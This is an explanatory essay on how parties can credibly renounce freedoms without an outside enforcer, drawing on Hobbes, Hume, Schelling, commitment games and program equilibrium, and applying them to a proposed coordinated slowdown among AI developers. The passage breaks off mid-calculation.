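# Credible mutual renunciation without an enforcer

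## What it means to give up a freedom credibly

In a mutual renunciation, two or more parties each give up a claim or a freedom they now have, such as the freedom to build a weapon or to train a larger AI model, because each would be better off if all of them did. A renunciation is credible when the others have good reason to expect the party to keep to it. Usually the reason is that an outside enforcer, such as a court or a state, is able and willing to penalise whoever breaks the bargain. States have no such enforcer over them, and companies in different countries may have none unless their governments step in. Philosophers have written about this problem since at least the seventeenth century. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, took it up around 1950.

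The companies that build the most capable AI systems provide a current example. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) described how much of its development work the company had handed over to its own Claude models, and warned that people might lose control of systems able to build their successors. In a passage reproduced by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did the same "in a verifiable manner". That week its rival OpenAI held that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must settle the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Yet by late July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling reporters about "the need to pace it", meaning to slow AI progress deliberately without stopping it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)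 reported that remark and a petition from more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, who conceded that no lab could realistically slow down on its own.

In the simplest case, two developers, A and B, each say they would slow down if they were sure the other would too. Each would rather both slow down than both race. Each might do better still, at least commercially, by racing while the other slows down, and each would do worst by slowing down alone. No outside party will penalise a developer that cheats. The question is what would have to be true of B, and what A would have to know about B, for A to have good reason to slow down.

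### Hobbes and Hume on going first

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), posed the problem for people who live under no government. He argued that in that condition everyone has a right to everything, even to other people's bodies, so nobody is safe, and that peace requires each person to lay down some of this right. He defined laying down a right as giving up the liberty to hinder someone else from enjoying their own right to the same thing. The other person gains no new right, since they already had a right to everything, and third parties may still hinder them. A person *renounces* a right when he does not care who benefits, and *transfers* it when he means the benefit to go to someone in particular. A state that scrapped its weapons for the sake of peace in general would be renouncing a right in this sense, whereas one that ceded a province to a neighbour would be transferring one. The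 difference matters little for credibility, since in both cases other people have to rely on the right staying laid down.

Hobbes thought a person had a duty to be willing to lay down the right only "when others are so too", because someone who does it alone exposes himself "to Prey", which no one is obliged to do. He also thought some rights cannot be laid down at all. A covenant not to defend oneself against force is void, because nobody can be understood to aim at his own good by it. If he was right, a party that regards some weapon as its only means of survival will have trouble convincing anyone that it has given the weapon up for good.

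The difficulty arises when performance is delayed. Hobbes calls the mutual transfer of rights a contract, and he calls it a covenant when one or both sides are trusted to perform later. Where no common power stands over the parties, he argues, a covenant in which neither performs at once is void "upon any reasonable suspition", because words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and so "does but betray himselfe to his enemy". But Hobbes adds that the suspicion must rest on something that has come up since the agreement, because a fear that did not stop a man from promising cannot excuse him from performing.

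Hobbes thought that promises get their strength from fear of what will happen if they are broken. Pride in appearing not to need to break one's word could also support a promise, but he thought it too rare to count on. He thought fear of the injured party was weak too, since without a government nobody knows which side is stronger until they have fought. He concluded in the seventeenth chapter of Leviathan that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words", and his remedy was a sovereign with the power to compel performance. He also argued, against a character he calls the Foole, that once one side has performed, the other has reason to do so too. Hobbes knew that sovereigns cannot use his remedy among themselves. He observed that kings live towards one another in the posture of gladiators, with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours.

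David Hume told a version of the story without violence in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbours grow corn. One field is ripe today and the other will be ripe tomorrow, and both farmers would profit if each helped on the other's day. Neither has any kindness for the other, and each knows this. The farmer whose turn it is to help first expects no help in return, so he stays at home, and the next day his neighbour does the same. Both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". Neither farmer has lied, and the example is hard to dismiss because each has reasoned correctly from what he knows about the other.

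### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theorists study this situation as the prisoner's dilemma. Steven Kuhn's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation who in 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. Each of the two players either cooperates, which here means giving up the freedom, or defects, which means keeping it and taking whatever benefit the other's restraint brings. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

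| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. Any numbers in the same order would create the same dilemma. The numbers cover everything a player cares about, so if A cares about the public as well as its own revenue, they already include that concern.

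If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better for A whatever B does, which means it dominates cooperation. A can work this out without guessing B's choice or knowing B's payoffs. The same holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

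Trust does not remove the temptation to defect, and in this game it makes the temptation slightly stronger. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, so defecting is better by 1 + *p*. This advantage rises from 1 when A is sure that B will defect to 2 when A is sure that B will cooperate, so A gains most by cheating a partner it trusts completely. The calculation assumes that A's choice has no influence on B's, and several proposed ways out of the dilemma challenge that assumption.

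Letting the players move in turn doesn't change the outcome, as Hume's example of two farmers shows. If the first farmer helps, the second can return the help for a payoff of 3 or stay at home for 5. He stays at home, and the first gets 0. The first farmer foresees this, so he doesn't help and gets 1. Hobbes makes the same point about the party who performs first.

The stag hunt looks similar but works quite differently. In Rousseau's story, hunters who keep to their posts can bring down a deer together, but any of them can leave to catch a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Brian Skyrms, 2004) gives the game these payoffs.

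| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 4 by hunting stag too and only 3 by leaving to hunt hare. An agreement to hunt stag is therefore self-enforcing, since each hunter prefers to keep it as long as the other does. But hunting hare together is also an equilibrium, and a safer one, because hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p, so a hunter should choose it only if he thinks p is above 75%. If he thinks his partner is as likely to leave as to stay, he expects only 2 from the stag and hunts hare instead.

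These hunters need only assurance, which they can get. If A hunts stag first and B can see it, B will join in because B prefers 4 to 3, so A can safely go first. Even without seeing the other's move, people are often more willing to take the risk than the payoffs justify. In a series of experiments that Skyrms describes, hunting stag was the most common choice in the first round. Over repeated rounds, groups that started with enough stag hunters nearly always ended up all hunting stag, while those that started with too few switched to hare.

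Assurance is harder to get when more parties are involved. Suppose the hunt fails unless everyone stays, and A is 90% confident, independently, that each of the others will stay. With two others, the chance that they all stay is 81%, so A should hunt stag. With three, it is about 73%, which is below the threshold. Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced labs in several countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* accordingly treats the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

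Axios calls AI developers' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". Anthropic's sentence, taken at face value, instead describes a stag hunter, who will hold back once it can see that the others are holding back. The difference matters because good inspection would be enough for two stag hunters, whereas two players with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 would inspect each other, find that the other had slowed down, and race anyway. It is hard to tell from outside which game the developers are in, because a player with prisoner's dilemma payoffs who means to defect gains 4 by talking its rival into cooperating (5 instead of 1), and so has good reason to sound like a stag hunter.

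### Renunciations, promises and threats

A party that states an intention to restrain itself is only reporting what it currently plans to do, which falls short of renunciation. Hume called this a resolution and observed that by itself it creates no obligation. Making the plan fully visible does not make it any firmer. Kuhn, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines players whose intentions everyone can see, and asks why anyone should expect them to carry out an intention they would benefit from ignoring.

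A prediction is weaker in one respect, since it need not report a plan. Anyone with evidence can predict what a party will do, including the party itself. On a close reading, Anthropic's sentence is a prediction. The company *expects* that it *would* slow down under certain conditions, and it gives nothing up by writing this.

In Hume's account, someone who promises expresses a resolution and also "subjects himself to the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails. This was Hume's solution for the farmers, and it needs no sovereign, because the neighbours impose the penalty themselves by refusing to deal with him. It works only if they find out and he wants their help again. The promisor also keeps the ability to do what he has promised not to do. Hobbes made a related distinction about gifts. A man who says "I will give" tomorrow has transferred nothing yet, while one who gives today,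 for delivery tomorrow, has already transferred the future right to the gift.

Renunciation is most burdensome when it works, because the party has to do without what it gave up for as long as the arrangement lasts, and it has a new chance to take it back every day. By contrast, a party that threatens to do something unwelcome unless the other complies never has to carry out the threat if it works, so making the threat may be very little burden.

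Renunciation means actually giving up a freedom, and a commitment is any step taken now that changes what a party will or can do later. A government that melts down its only missile has renounced a freedom and made a commitment. A promise is a commitment to the extent that fear of losing trust will change what the promisor does, which may be a lot or hardly at all.

Parties can renounce a freedom alone or together. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who unilaterally switches from mutual defection to cooperation lowers its own payoff from 1 to 0, raises the other's from 1 to 5, and gives the other no reason to follow. In the stag hunt, the same switch is enough to bring about the better outcome if the other player can see it in time. With more than two parties, much depends on what a lone holdout can do. A neighbour who will not contribute to a common project may just benefit from it anyway.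 Kuhn reports a worse case from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which everyone disarms except one, who can then subjugate the rest and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. In the ordinary two-player dilemma, a lone defector always leaves the other player worse off in this way, with 0 instead of the 1 from mutual defection.

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping its commitment, while enforcement means penalizing it for a breach. The systems that Anthropic says a credible slowdown would require are for verification. They would let developers check that others had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. OpenAI's appeal to governments is closer to enforcement, Hobbes's "sword". In a single prisoner's dilemma, verification after the fact doesn't help A, which learns that it was cheated but still gets 0. Verification is useful if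 it comes early enough for A to withhold its own cooperation or make B regret the breach.

### Two senses of "no one can punish"

People who say that no one can punish a defector may mean only that there is no outside enforcer. The parties can still retaliate, for instance by ending their cooperation. If B defects, it gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. But if A refuses to cooperate from then on, B gets 1 in each later dealing where it could have had 3, a loss of 2 every time. Skyrms works through an example in which the prospect of further rounds turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. That is an improvement, though the players must still trust each other enough to begin.

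Or they may mean that no one, including the parties, can impose any later cost. The two may never deal with each other again, or the defection may put the defector out of reach, as when one state disarms and its neighbour promptly conquers it. A developer that used its rivals' restraint to gain an unassailable lead would be in the same position as the conquering neighbour. This problem is much harder, because neither retaliation nor Hume's loss of trust can deter defection, and only the payoffs of the single play remain. Arguments about credible renunciation differ in which of the two situations they assume, and a result that holds in the first may fail in the second. Arguments from reputation and repeated dealings need the first, while those that rely on lost abilities, readable commitments or dispositions are meant to work in both.

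A might have any of four grounds for relying on B. B may be unable to defect because it has destroyed or handed over the means of doing so. B may have made a conditional commitment to cooperate if A is committed to cooperating too. B may be disposed not to defect even when it would gain by defecting, and A may be able to recognise this. Or B may stand to lose more later than it would gain now by defecting, provided that someone can still impose the loss.

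## Removing one's own options

The simplest reason for A to rely on B is that B can no longer defect. If B has destroyed the means of defecting, A doesn't need to judge B's character or plans. But B has then given up something that might have been useful, and it isn't obvious why a self-interested party would do this.

Someone who chooses alone and trusts himself gains nothing from having fewer options, since he can ignore the ones he doesn't want. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), explained why having fewer options can help when the result also depends on someone else's choice. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer then bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than it is worth to him. If the seller understands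 this, he can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The bet works only if it is irreversible and the seller knows about it and understands it. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and a bet that can be cancelled this way doesn't bind the buyer. If the seller never hears of the bet, or doesn't see how it changes the buyer's incentives, he will hold out for more, and the buyer will have made what Schelling calls a "needless surrender of flexibility".

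Unlike the house buyer, who limits his own options at the seller's expense, a party that renounces something limits its options for the other side's benefit, in the hope of getting something back. Schelling's example is a corporation's right to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but no one would lend to a company that could not be. Where no court is available, the parties may have to change the physical facts. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness.

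Visibility is often the hardest of the three conditions to meet, because a country without the weapon has nothing to show. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) argues that a nation close to acquiring an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon may have good reason to renounce it, if there is any way to do so, since a frightened enemy might otherwise strike first. It also cites the physicist Leo Szilard's observation that a country might want to protect foreign spies from prosecution, because they may be the only people who can persuade the enemy that no attack is coming.

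### Deleting "defect" before play

Adding a stage before each of the games in the previous section shows what self-binding can achieve. In this stage, each party may delete one of its two options, and then they play with what is left. Deletions are permanent, and both parties see and fully understand them before they play.

In the stag hunt, only one player needs to delete an option for both to hunt stag. If A deletes "hare", B knows that A will hunt stag and joins in, just as it would if it had seen A move first. A doesn't need a promise from B, but it must be right about B's payoffs, because if B secretly prefers hare, A gets 0.

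In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose A deletes "defect" and B keeps it. B then defects, so B gets 5 and A gets 0. If both delete it they get 3 each, and if neither does they get 1 each. The choice to renounce is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, with "delete" in place of "cooperate" and "keep" in place of "defect". Keeping the option is better for A whatever B does (5 against 3 if B deletes, 1 against 0 if B keeps), and the same is true for B, so both keep it. Adding an earlier stage, in which the parties could give up the freedom to keep the option, would reproduce the problem.

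A's renunciation is credible, but A has given up the option whether or not B does the same. B believes A completely and takes advantage of the renunciation.

Some cases lie between these two games. Suppose A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B has those of the stag hunt.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 3 |

Without deletions, A defects because defecting is better for A whatever B does. B foresees this and defects too, so A gets 1 and B gets 3. If A deletes "defect", B prefers 4 to 3 and cooperates, which raises A's payoff from 1 to 3. Schelling compares a game of this kind with a prisoner's dilemma and notes that in the dilemma both players must promise, whereas here one player's promise "brings its own reward". The player who gains by giving up the option is the one tempted to misuse it. If B deleted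 "defect" instead, A would defect and B would get nothing.

This matters for AI developers because Axios and Anthropic describe the developers' situation differently. If only one of two developers would race against a rival that had slowed down, that developer could bring about a mutual slowdown by making itself unable to race. If both would race against a slowed rival, neither can bring about a mutual slowdown alone.

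Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, worked out how far this generalises. In their model, two players simultaneously rule out parts of their range of actions, as a politician does by promising not to raise taxes by more than a certain amount, and then choose from what remains. They prove that in any outcome the players can reach this way, at least one of them is doing what it would choose anyway, given what the other does. The actions lie on a continuous scale, so the results apply to parties choosing how much to restrain themselves, and not directly to a choice between two options.

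Suppose both players were holding back more than they wanted to, each stopped only by the limit it had set itself. Either player could have gained by setting a slightly looser limit, because the other would still have been stuck at its own limit and would not have reacted. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither player ever wants to restrain itself, whatever the other does, so self-imposed limits cannot produce mutual restraint.

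Letting the players tighten their limits over many rounds before they act does not help either. Bade and colleagues find that the players can reach exactly the same outcomes with one round as with any larger number. In some other games, however, the players can do better than in any Nash equilibrium of the original game, according to the published version, Bade, Haeringer and Renou's *Bilateral commitment* (2009). The 2006 version applies the model to countries that compete for capital by cutting taxes, and argues that such limits can moderate the race to the bottom.

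Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, shows, however, that two players may reach an efficient result in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times if they can first delete some of their strategies for the whole series. A strategy for the series is a complete plan for responding to whatever the other player does. A player can therefore delete some plans and keep those that answer cooperation with cooperation, which is close to making a conditional commitment.

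### When others see the renunciation imperfectly

A real inspector makes mistakes, and Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even very rare mistakes can make a commitment worthless. His argument applies to the mixed game above, where A gains by deleting "defect". Suppose an inspector tells B whether A has deleted it and is right 99% of the time.

If B is certain that A will delete the option, B will treat any report to the contrary as an error by the inspector and cooperate regardless. A can foresee this, so A keeps the option, defects and gets 5, which means B was wrong to be certain. In the only equilibrium where neither party randomises, A keeps "defect", B expects this, and the inspector makes no difference. This would hold even if the inspector were right 99.99% of the time. The problem doesn't arise in the stag hunt, because A would want to hunt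 stag with a willing partner even if B could see nothing.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result holds only if one ignores equilibria in which the parties randomise. When the noise is small, there is also an equilibrium very close to the one with perfect visibility, and they gave reasons for expecting players to settle on it. With the 99% inspector, A deletes the option about 99.7% of the time. Because A occasionally keeps it, B has a reason to take bad reports seriously. B cooperates after every good report and after roughly half of the bad ones. A gets 2.98 on average, compared with 3 if B could see perfectly.

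If B has a little doubt about what kind of party A is, the parties don't have to randomise literally. With these payoffs, B will act on a bad report if it thinks the chance that A has cheated is more than about 1 in 300. If B thinks that 1% of parties in A's position would cheat whatever happens, an A that is free to choose gets 2.97 on average by deleting the option and 1.04 by keeping it. Bagwell's result therefore seems to matter much less in practice, since few governments or companies are as sure of their rivals as his argument requires.

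The argument also depends on whether the inspector raises false alarms. Suppose the inspector misses a hidden weapon 40% of the time but never reports one that isn't there. If A keeps its weapon, it gets 5 when the inspector misses it and 1 when the inspector finds it. That averages 2.6, which is less than the 3 A gets by giving the weapon up. B always acts on a report of a weapon because it knows the report can't be a mistake. An inspector who often misses weapons but has physical proof of the ones found may therefore be more useful here than a very accurate inspector whose alarms B can dismiss as mistakes.

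### Hostages

Schelling describes a commitment as a visible and irreversible reduction in some of one's own payoffs. Deleting an option is the extreme case, and a smaller reduction may be enough. Suppose A hands over a hostage, which can be a person or anything else of value, and A will lose the hostage by defecting. If the hostage is worth *h* to A, A's payoff from defecting falls from 5 to 5 − *h* when B cooperates, and from 1 to 1 − *h* when B defects. If *h* is above 2, A does better by cooperating whatever B does. If both parties give hostages worth more than 2, both cooperate.

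A smaller hostage can create a different problem, in which each party wants to defect while the other cooperates. If each hostage is worth 1.5, a party still gets more by defecting against a cooperator (3.5) than by cooperating too (3). But if both defect, each gets −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it would get by cooperating while the other defects. If each defects expecting the other to cooperate, both end up worse off than if they had exchanged no hostages.

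The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). He distinguished credible threats, which one side makes to pre-empt an advantage, from credible commitments, in which both sides act to safeguard their relationship. He observed that both appear mainly where firms have made irreversible, specialised investments. A supplier that builds a factory useful to only one customer has in effect given a hostage, because the factory loses most of its value if the two stop trading.

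Without an outside enforcer, however, someone still has to hold the hostage, and the natural holder is the other party. If A gives B gold, B may keep it even though A has cooperated, and justify this by accusing A of a breach. The hostage should therefore be something the giver values but the holder does not. Schelling, for example, describes a kidnapper who wants to release his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim can confess to an act he could be blackmailed for, or commit one in front of the kidnapper if he has nothing to confess. The kidnapper may have no use for the secret except to guarantee the victim's silence. But a holder can demand a ransom even for a hostage that is worthless to him, so the giver still has to trust him to some extent.

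The holder of a hostage must also know how much the giver cares about the hostage. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court but cannot dispel the enemy's suspicion that he dislikes her. He also suggests, apparently in earnest, that sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in the Soviet Union would rule out an American surprise attack, though he was not sure the Russians would be convinced. Two countries can get much the same effect without moving anyone if they agree to leave their populations undefended, because each then holds the other's whole population hostage.

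Schelling adds the condition that neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate. A party that wins outright by defecting also recovers its hostage or puts it out of reach, so hostages work best when the parties can still hurt each other after a breach. Hostages are also limited by what the parties have to offer. If a developer expected a lead in AI to be worth more than the whole company, no deposit from the company's assets would be large enough to deter it from defecting.

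### Who surrenders first

Handing over a hostage is itself a surrender, and whoever does it first risks that the other will not follow. If the parties could swap hostages, or deletions, so that either both surrenders happened or neither did, the prisoner's dilemma would be easy, because each party would be choosing between a payoff of 3 if both surrender and 1 if neither does. Computer scientists call the problem of arranging such a swap "fair exchange", and they have studied it mainly for people who trade signatures or other digital goods over a network.

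Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi proved in 1980 that no deterministic procedure, one that leaves nothing to chance, can guarantee fairness when two people sign a contract by exchanging messages, unless a trusted third party takes part. At the start neither has the other's binding signature, and at the end both do. Since messages arrive one at a time, at some point one person must have a binding signature while the other still lacks one, and the person who has it can then stop sending messages.

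Using chance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Richard Cleve showed in 1986 that when two parties toss a coin by exchanging messages, one of them can always bias the result by quitting at a moment that suits them. Ten times as many rounds can reduce this bias to about a tenth at best. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner argued in 1999 that fair exchange in general is impossible without a trusted third party, by connecting it to the problem of getting separate computers to agree on a decision, for which impossibility proofs already existed.

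The third party in these results has a much smaller job than Hobbes's sovereign. It collects both items, checks them and passes them on together, and never has to penalise anyone. Schelling remarks that two people who do not trust each other may find a third person whom both trust, and let him hold the stakes. Secure hardware and smart contracts (programs that run on a ledger no single party controls) are attempts to have a machine do the same job.

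The impossibility results are about messages. Physical surrender can be easier in one respect, because two governments can watch each other crush a missile at the same moment, and either can stop if the other does. But this only shows that those two missiles are gone, not whether either government has hidden others. It also doesn't solve the deletion game unless each side can hold back until it sees the other begin, since two parties that act at the same time can still choose differently.

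### Surrender in small steps

Parties who cannot exchange everything at once can reduce what is at stake at any one moment. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money. If they divide the gifts into many small payments and take turns, each can test the other's good faith while never risking more than one payment. Schelling also recommends that parties facing a large issue settle some minor ones first, for practice, so that each can see that the other understands the value of being trusted.

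The running example can be divided into 100 steps, each with a hundredth of the original payoffs. A party that is cheated at one step gets 0 for that step instead of the 0.01 it would have got if both had defected, and it can then stop cooperating. The cheat gains 0.02. If the two would otherwise have cooperated to the end, a party that cheats at the first step also loses 0.02 at each of the 99 remaining steps, or 1.98 in all, which looks like a very good reason to be honest.

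But both parties will cheat at step 100, the last one, because cheating there gains 0.02 and there is no later cooperation to lose. Both know this at step 99. Since the other will cheat at step 100 whatever they do, honesty at step 99 gains them nothing, so they cheat there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so parties who follow it through, and who expect each other to do so, never begin. The argument requires a last step that both can identify in advance, so it doesn't apply if neither knows when the process will end.

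Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas studied a process without a last step in *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002). In their model, two parties choose how much to cooperate in each period, and neither can ever reduce its cooperation. A party that has been cheated can refuse to go further, but it cannot take back what it has given. Only the value of future steps therefore deters cheating. A party that surrendered nearly everything at once would have almost nothing left to withhold, so the parties have to raise their cooperation gradually.

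As the parties near full cooperation, the remaining steps become worth less, so the threat to withhold them weakens. When payoffs change smoothly with the level of cooperation, cooperation levels off before reaching the point that would be best for both, although very patient parties still get nearly all of the benefit. Irreversibility makes each step believable, but it also prevents a party from withdrawing its earlier concessions in retaliation.

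This seems to conflict with the finding that extra rounds of commitment change nothing. Bade and colleagues attribute the difference to when the parties receive their payoffs. In their model, payoffs depend only on the actions chosen after all the commitments are in place. In Lockwood and Thomas's model, the parties collect payoffs along the way, so each has something to lose at every stage. Countries that scrap missiles year by year are closer to Lockwood and Thomas's model if each reduction immediately makes both of them safer, and closer to Bade and colleagues' model if all that matters is who is stronger at the end.

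Giving something up in steps also requires that no single step matter far more than the rest. A state that has a hundred warheads and needs ten to deter an attack can scrap ninety gradually at little risk, but it may lose its deterrent when it goes from ten to nine.

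## Conditional commitments the other party can read

A player in a prisoner's dilemma who deletes the option to defect loses it whether or not the other player does the same, so neither wants to delete it. A conditional commitment avoids this problem because player A commits to cooperate only if player B has also committed to cooperate. B then gains nothing by refusing to commit, because A would remain free to defect.

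If A's commitment depends on B's and B's depends on A's, it is unclear what either has committed to. Two friends who each say "I'll go if you go" can both go or both stay at home without either breaking their word. A also has to be able to see what B has committed to. Computer programs are a convenient way to study both problems, because a program's text determines what it will do and other programs can read that text.

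### Cooperating with an exact copy

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that will choose for it. Before choosing, each program receives the other's source code, which is the text its author wrote. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* in 2004 for a set of programs from which no player can gain by replacing its own program alone. The program he used for the prisoner's dilemma was already twenty years old. Caspar Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits it to R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988). In plain words it has three lines:

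1. Read the other program's source code.
2. If it is identical to this program's source code, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

Without line 1, submitting a program would just be a roundabout way of choosing an action. Line 2 requires the program to have its own text for comparison. Programmers can write a program that reproduces its own text, or the rules of the game can supply the text. Line 3 protects the player who submitted the program and gives the other player a reason to submit the same one.

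The table shows the payoffs when each player can submit this copy-checker or one of two programs that ignore what they read.

| | B always defects | B always cooperates | B submits the copy-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A always defects** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A always cooperates** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A submits the copy-checker** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B submits the copy-checker, A gets 3 by submitting it too. If A submits any other program, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. The same holds for B, so mutual cooperation is stable even if the two play only once.

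A risks nothing by submitting the copy-checker. Against the first two programs, it does as well as always defecting, and against a copy of itself it gets 3 instead of 1. A can even publish its program first, with no way to change it later. B's best reply is then to copy it, and if B does anything else, A still gets at least 1. Unlike Hobbes's first performer, A doesn't have to act before knowing what the other will do, because its program acts only after reading B's.

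The copy-checker's weakness is that it treats any difference as a refusal. If B's version contains one extra space, both programs reach line 3 and each player gets 1. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld gave the example of a player who writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". This means the same as the original, but the copy-checker would defect against it. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on an exact text, but this is much less practical for two companies that write large programs at different times and for many purposes besides this game.

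Looser tests of a program's text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thought the winning program contained the right words and defected anyway.

A better test would check what the other program will do, regardless of how it is written, but no general method can determine this for every program. If each player's program simply runs the other's, A's program runs B's, which runs A's again, and so on, so neither reaches a decision. Researchers have found two ways around this problem, one using proofs and one using chance.

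### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Mihaly Barasz and colleagues published the proof-based method in 2014. Their program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. An extra space in the other program's source code makes no difference, because it doesn't change how that program behaves.

If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate. A's program cooperates only if it can prove that B's will, and B's only if it can prove that A's will, so the two proof searches might seem circular and likely to fail, which would make both programs defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and academics, of whom around 95% predicted defection.

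The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving statements. Löb showed that a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" for a particular statement can also prove the statement itself.

If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both would cooperate. The system can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both programs cooperate. The programs find this proof and cooperate.

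Critch and colleagues outline the proof in four steps, roughly as follows.

1. Construct a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both programs will cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for doing this.
2. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Combining this with S itself gives a proof that both programs will cooperate.
3. If there is a proof that both will cooperate, the programs will find it and cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs will cooperate. But that is exactly the content of S, so this reasoning is a proof of S.
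4. S therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

A player who submits a defecting program instead gets at most 1. As long as the axioms don't prove anything false, there is no proof that this program will cooperate, so the other program defects too.

A real program cannot search forever, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds when each program considers only proofs up to some maximum length, provided the maximum is large enough. The search may still be very slow, because the time needed to try every possible text in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs could try the known proof first and finish almost at once. In 2022 they conjectured that two such programs could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer, but left this as an open problem.

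A bigger obstacle is that the other program has to be simple enough to prove things about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such proofs may be difficult or impossible if the program is a large neural network, as today's most capable AI systems are.

The same logic can also produce mutual defection. Suppose two programs each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect. This rule seems more generous, but with enough time to search, both programs defect. If there were a proof that both defect, both would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem there is one. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to organisations that cooperate mainly because they know little about each other. They advise organisations to change their policy before revealing their inner workings, from giving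 the benefit of the doubt to cooperating once they know that the other side will. No real organisation searches for proofs in this way, so the advice rests on an analogy, but it gives some reason to doubt that transparency will always help two developers who each plan to slow down unless they expect the other to cheat.

### Cooperating after a simulation

Oesterheld's method in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) requires no proofs. His program cooperates outright with a small probability *e*. Otherwise it runs the other player's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies that program's move.

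Suppose both players submit this program with *e* at 5%. A's program will usually run B's, which will usually run A's again, and so on. Each program has a 5% chance of cooperating without running the other, so the chain is certain to end, after 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that result, up to A's actual program. The same happens on B's side, so the two players always cooperate.

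Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In his version, the earlier rounds happen only in simulation.

A defector can gain a little from the outright cooperation. If B submits a program that always defects, A's program cooperates with probability *e*, and B gets 5. Otherwise A's program copies the defection, and B gets 1. B's average is 5*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*, which is 1.2 when *e* is 5%. B would get 3 by cooperating, so defecting leaves B worse off as long as *e* is below 1/2. A averages 1 − *e*, or 0.95 when *e* is 5%, which is only 0.05 less than it would get from mutual defection.

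However, B could also submit a program that usually cooperates and occasionally defects at random. Suppose it cooperates with A's program with probability *q*. A's program then cooperates with probability *c* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*. B gets 3 when both cooperate, 5 when only A does, 0 when only B does and 1 when neither does, so its average payoff is

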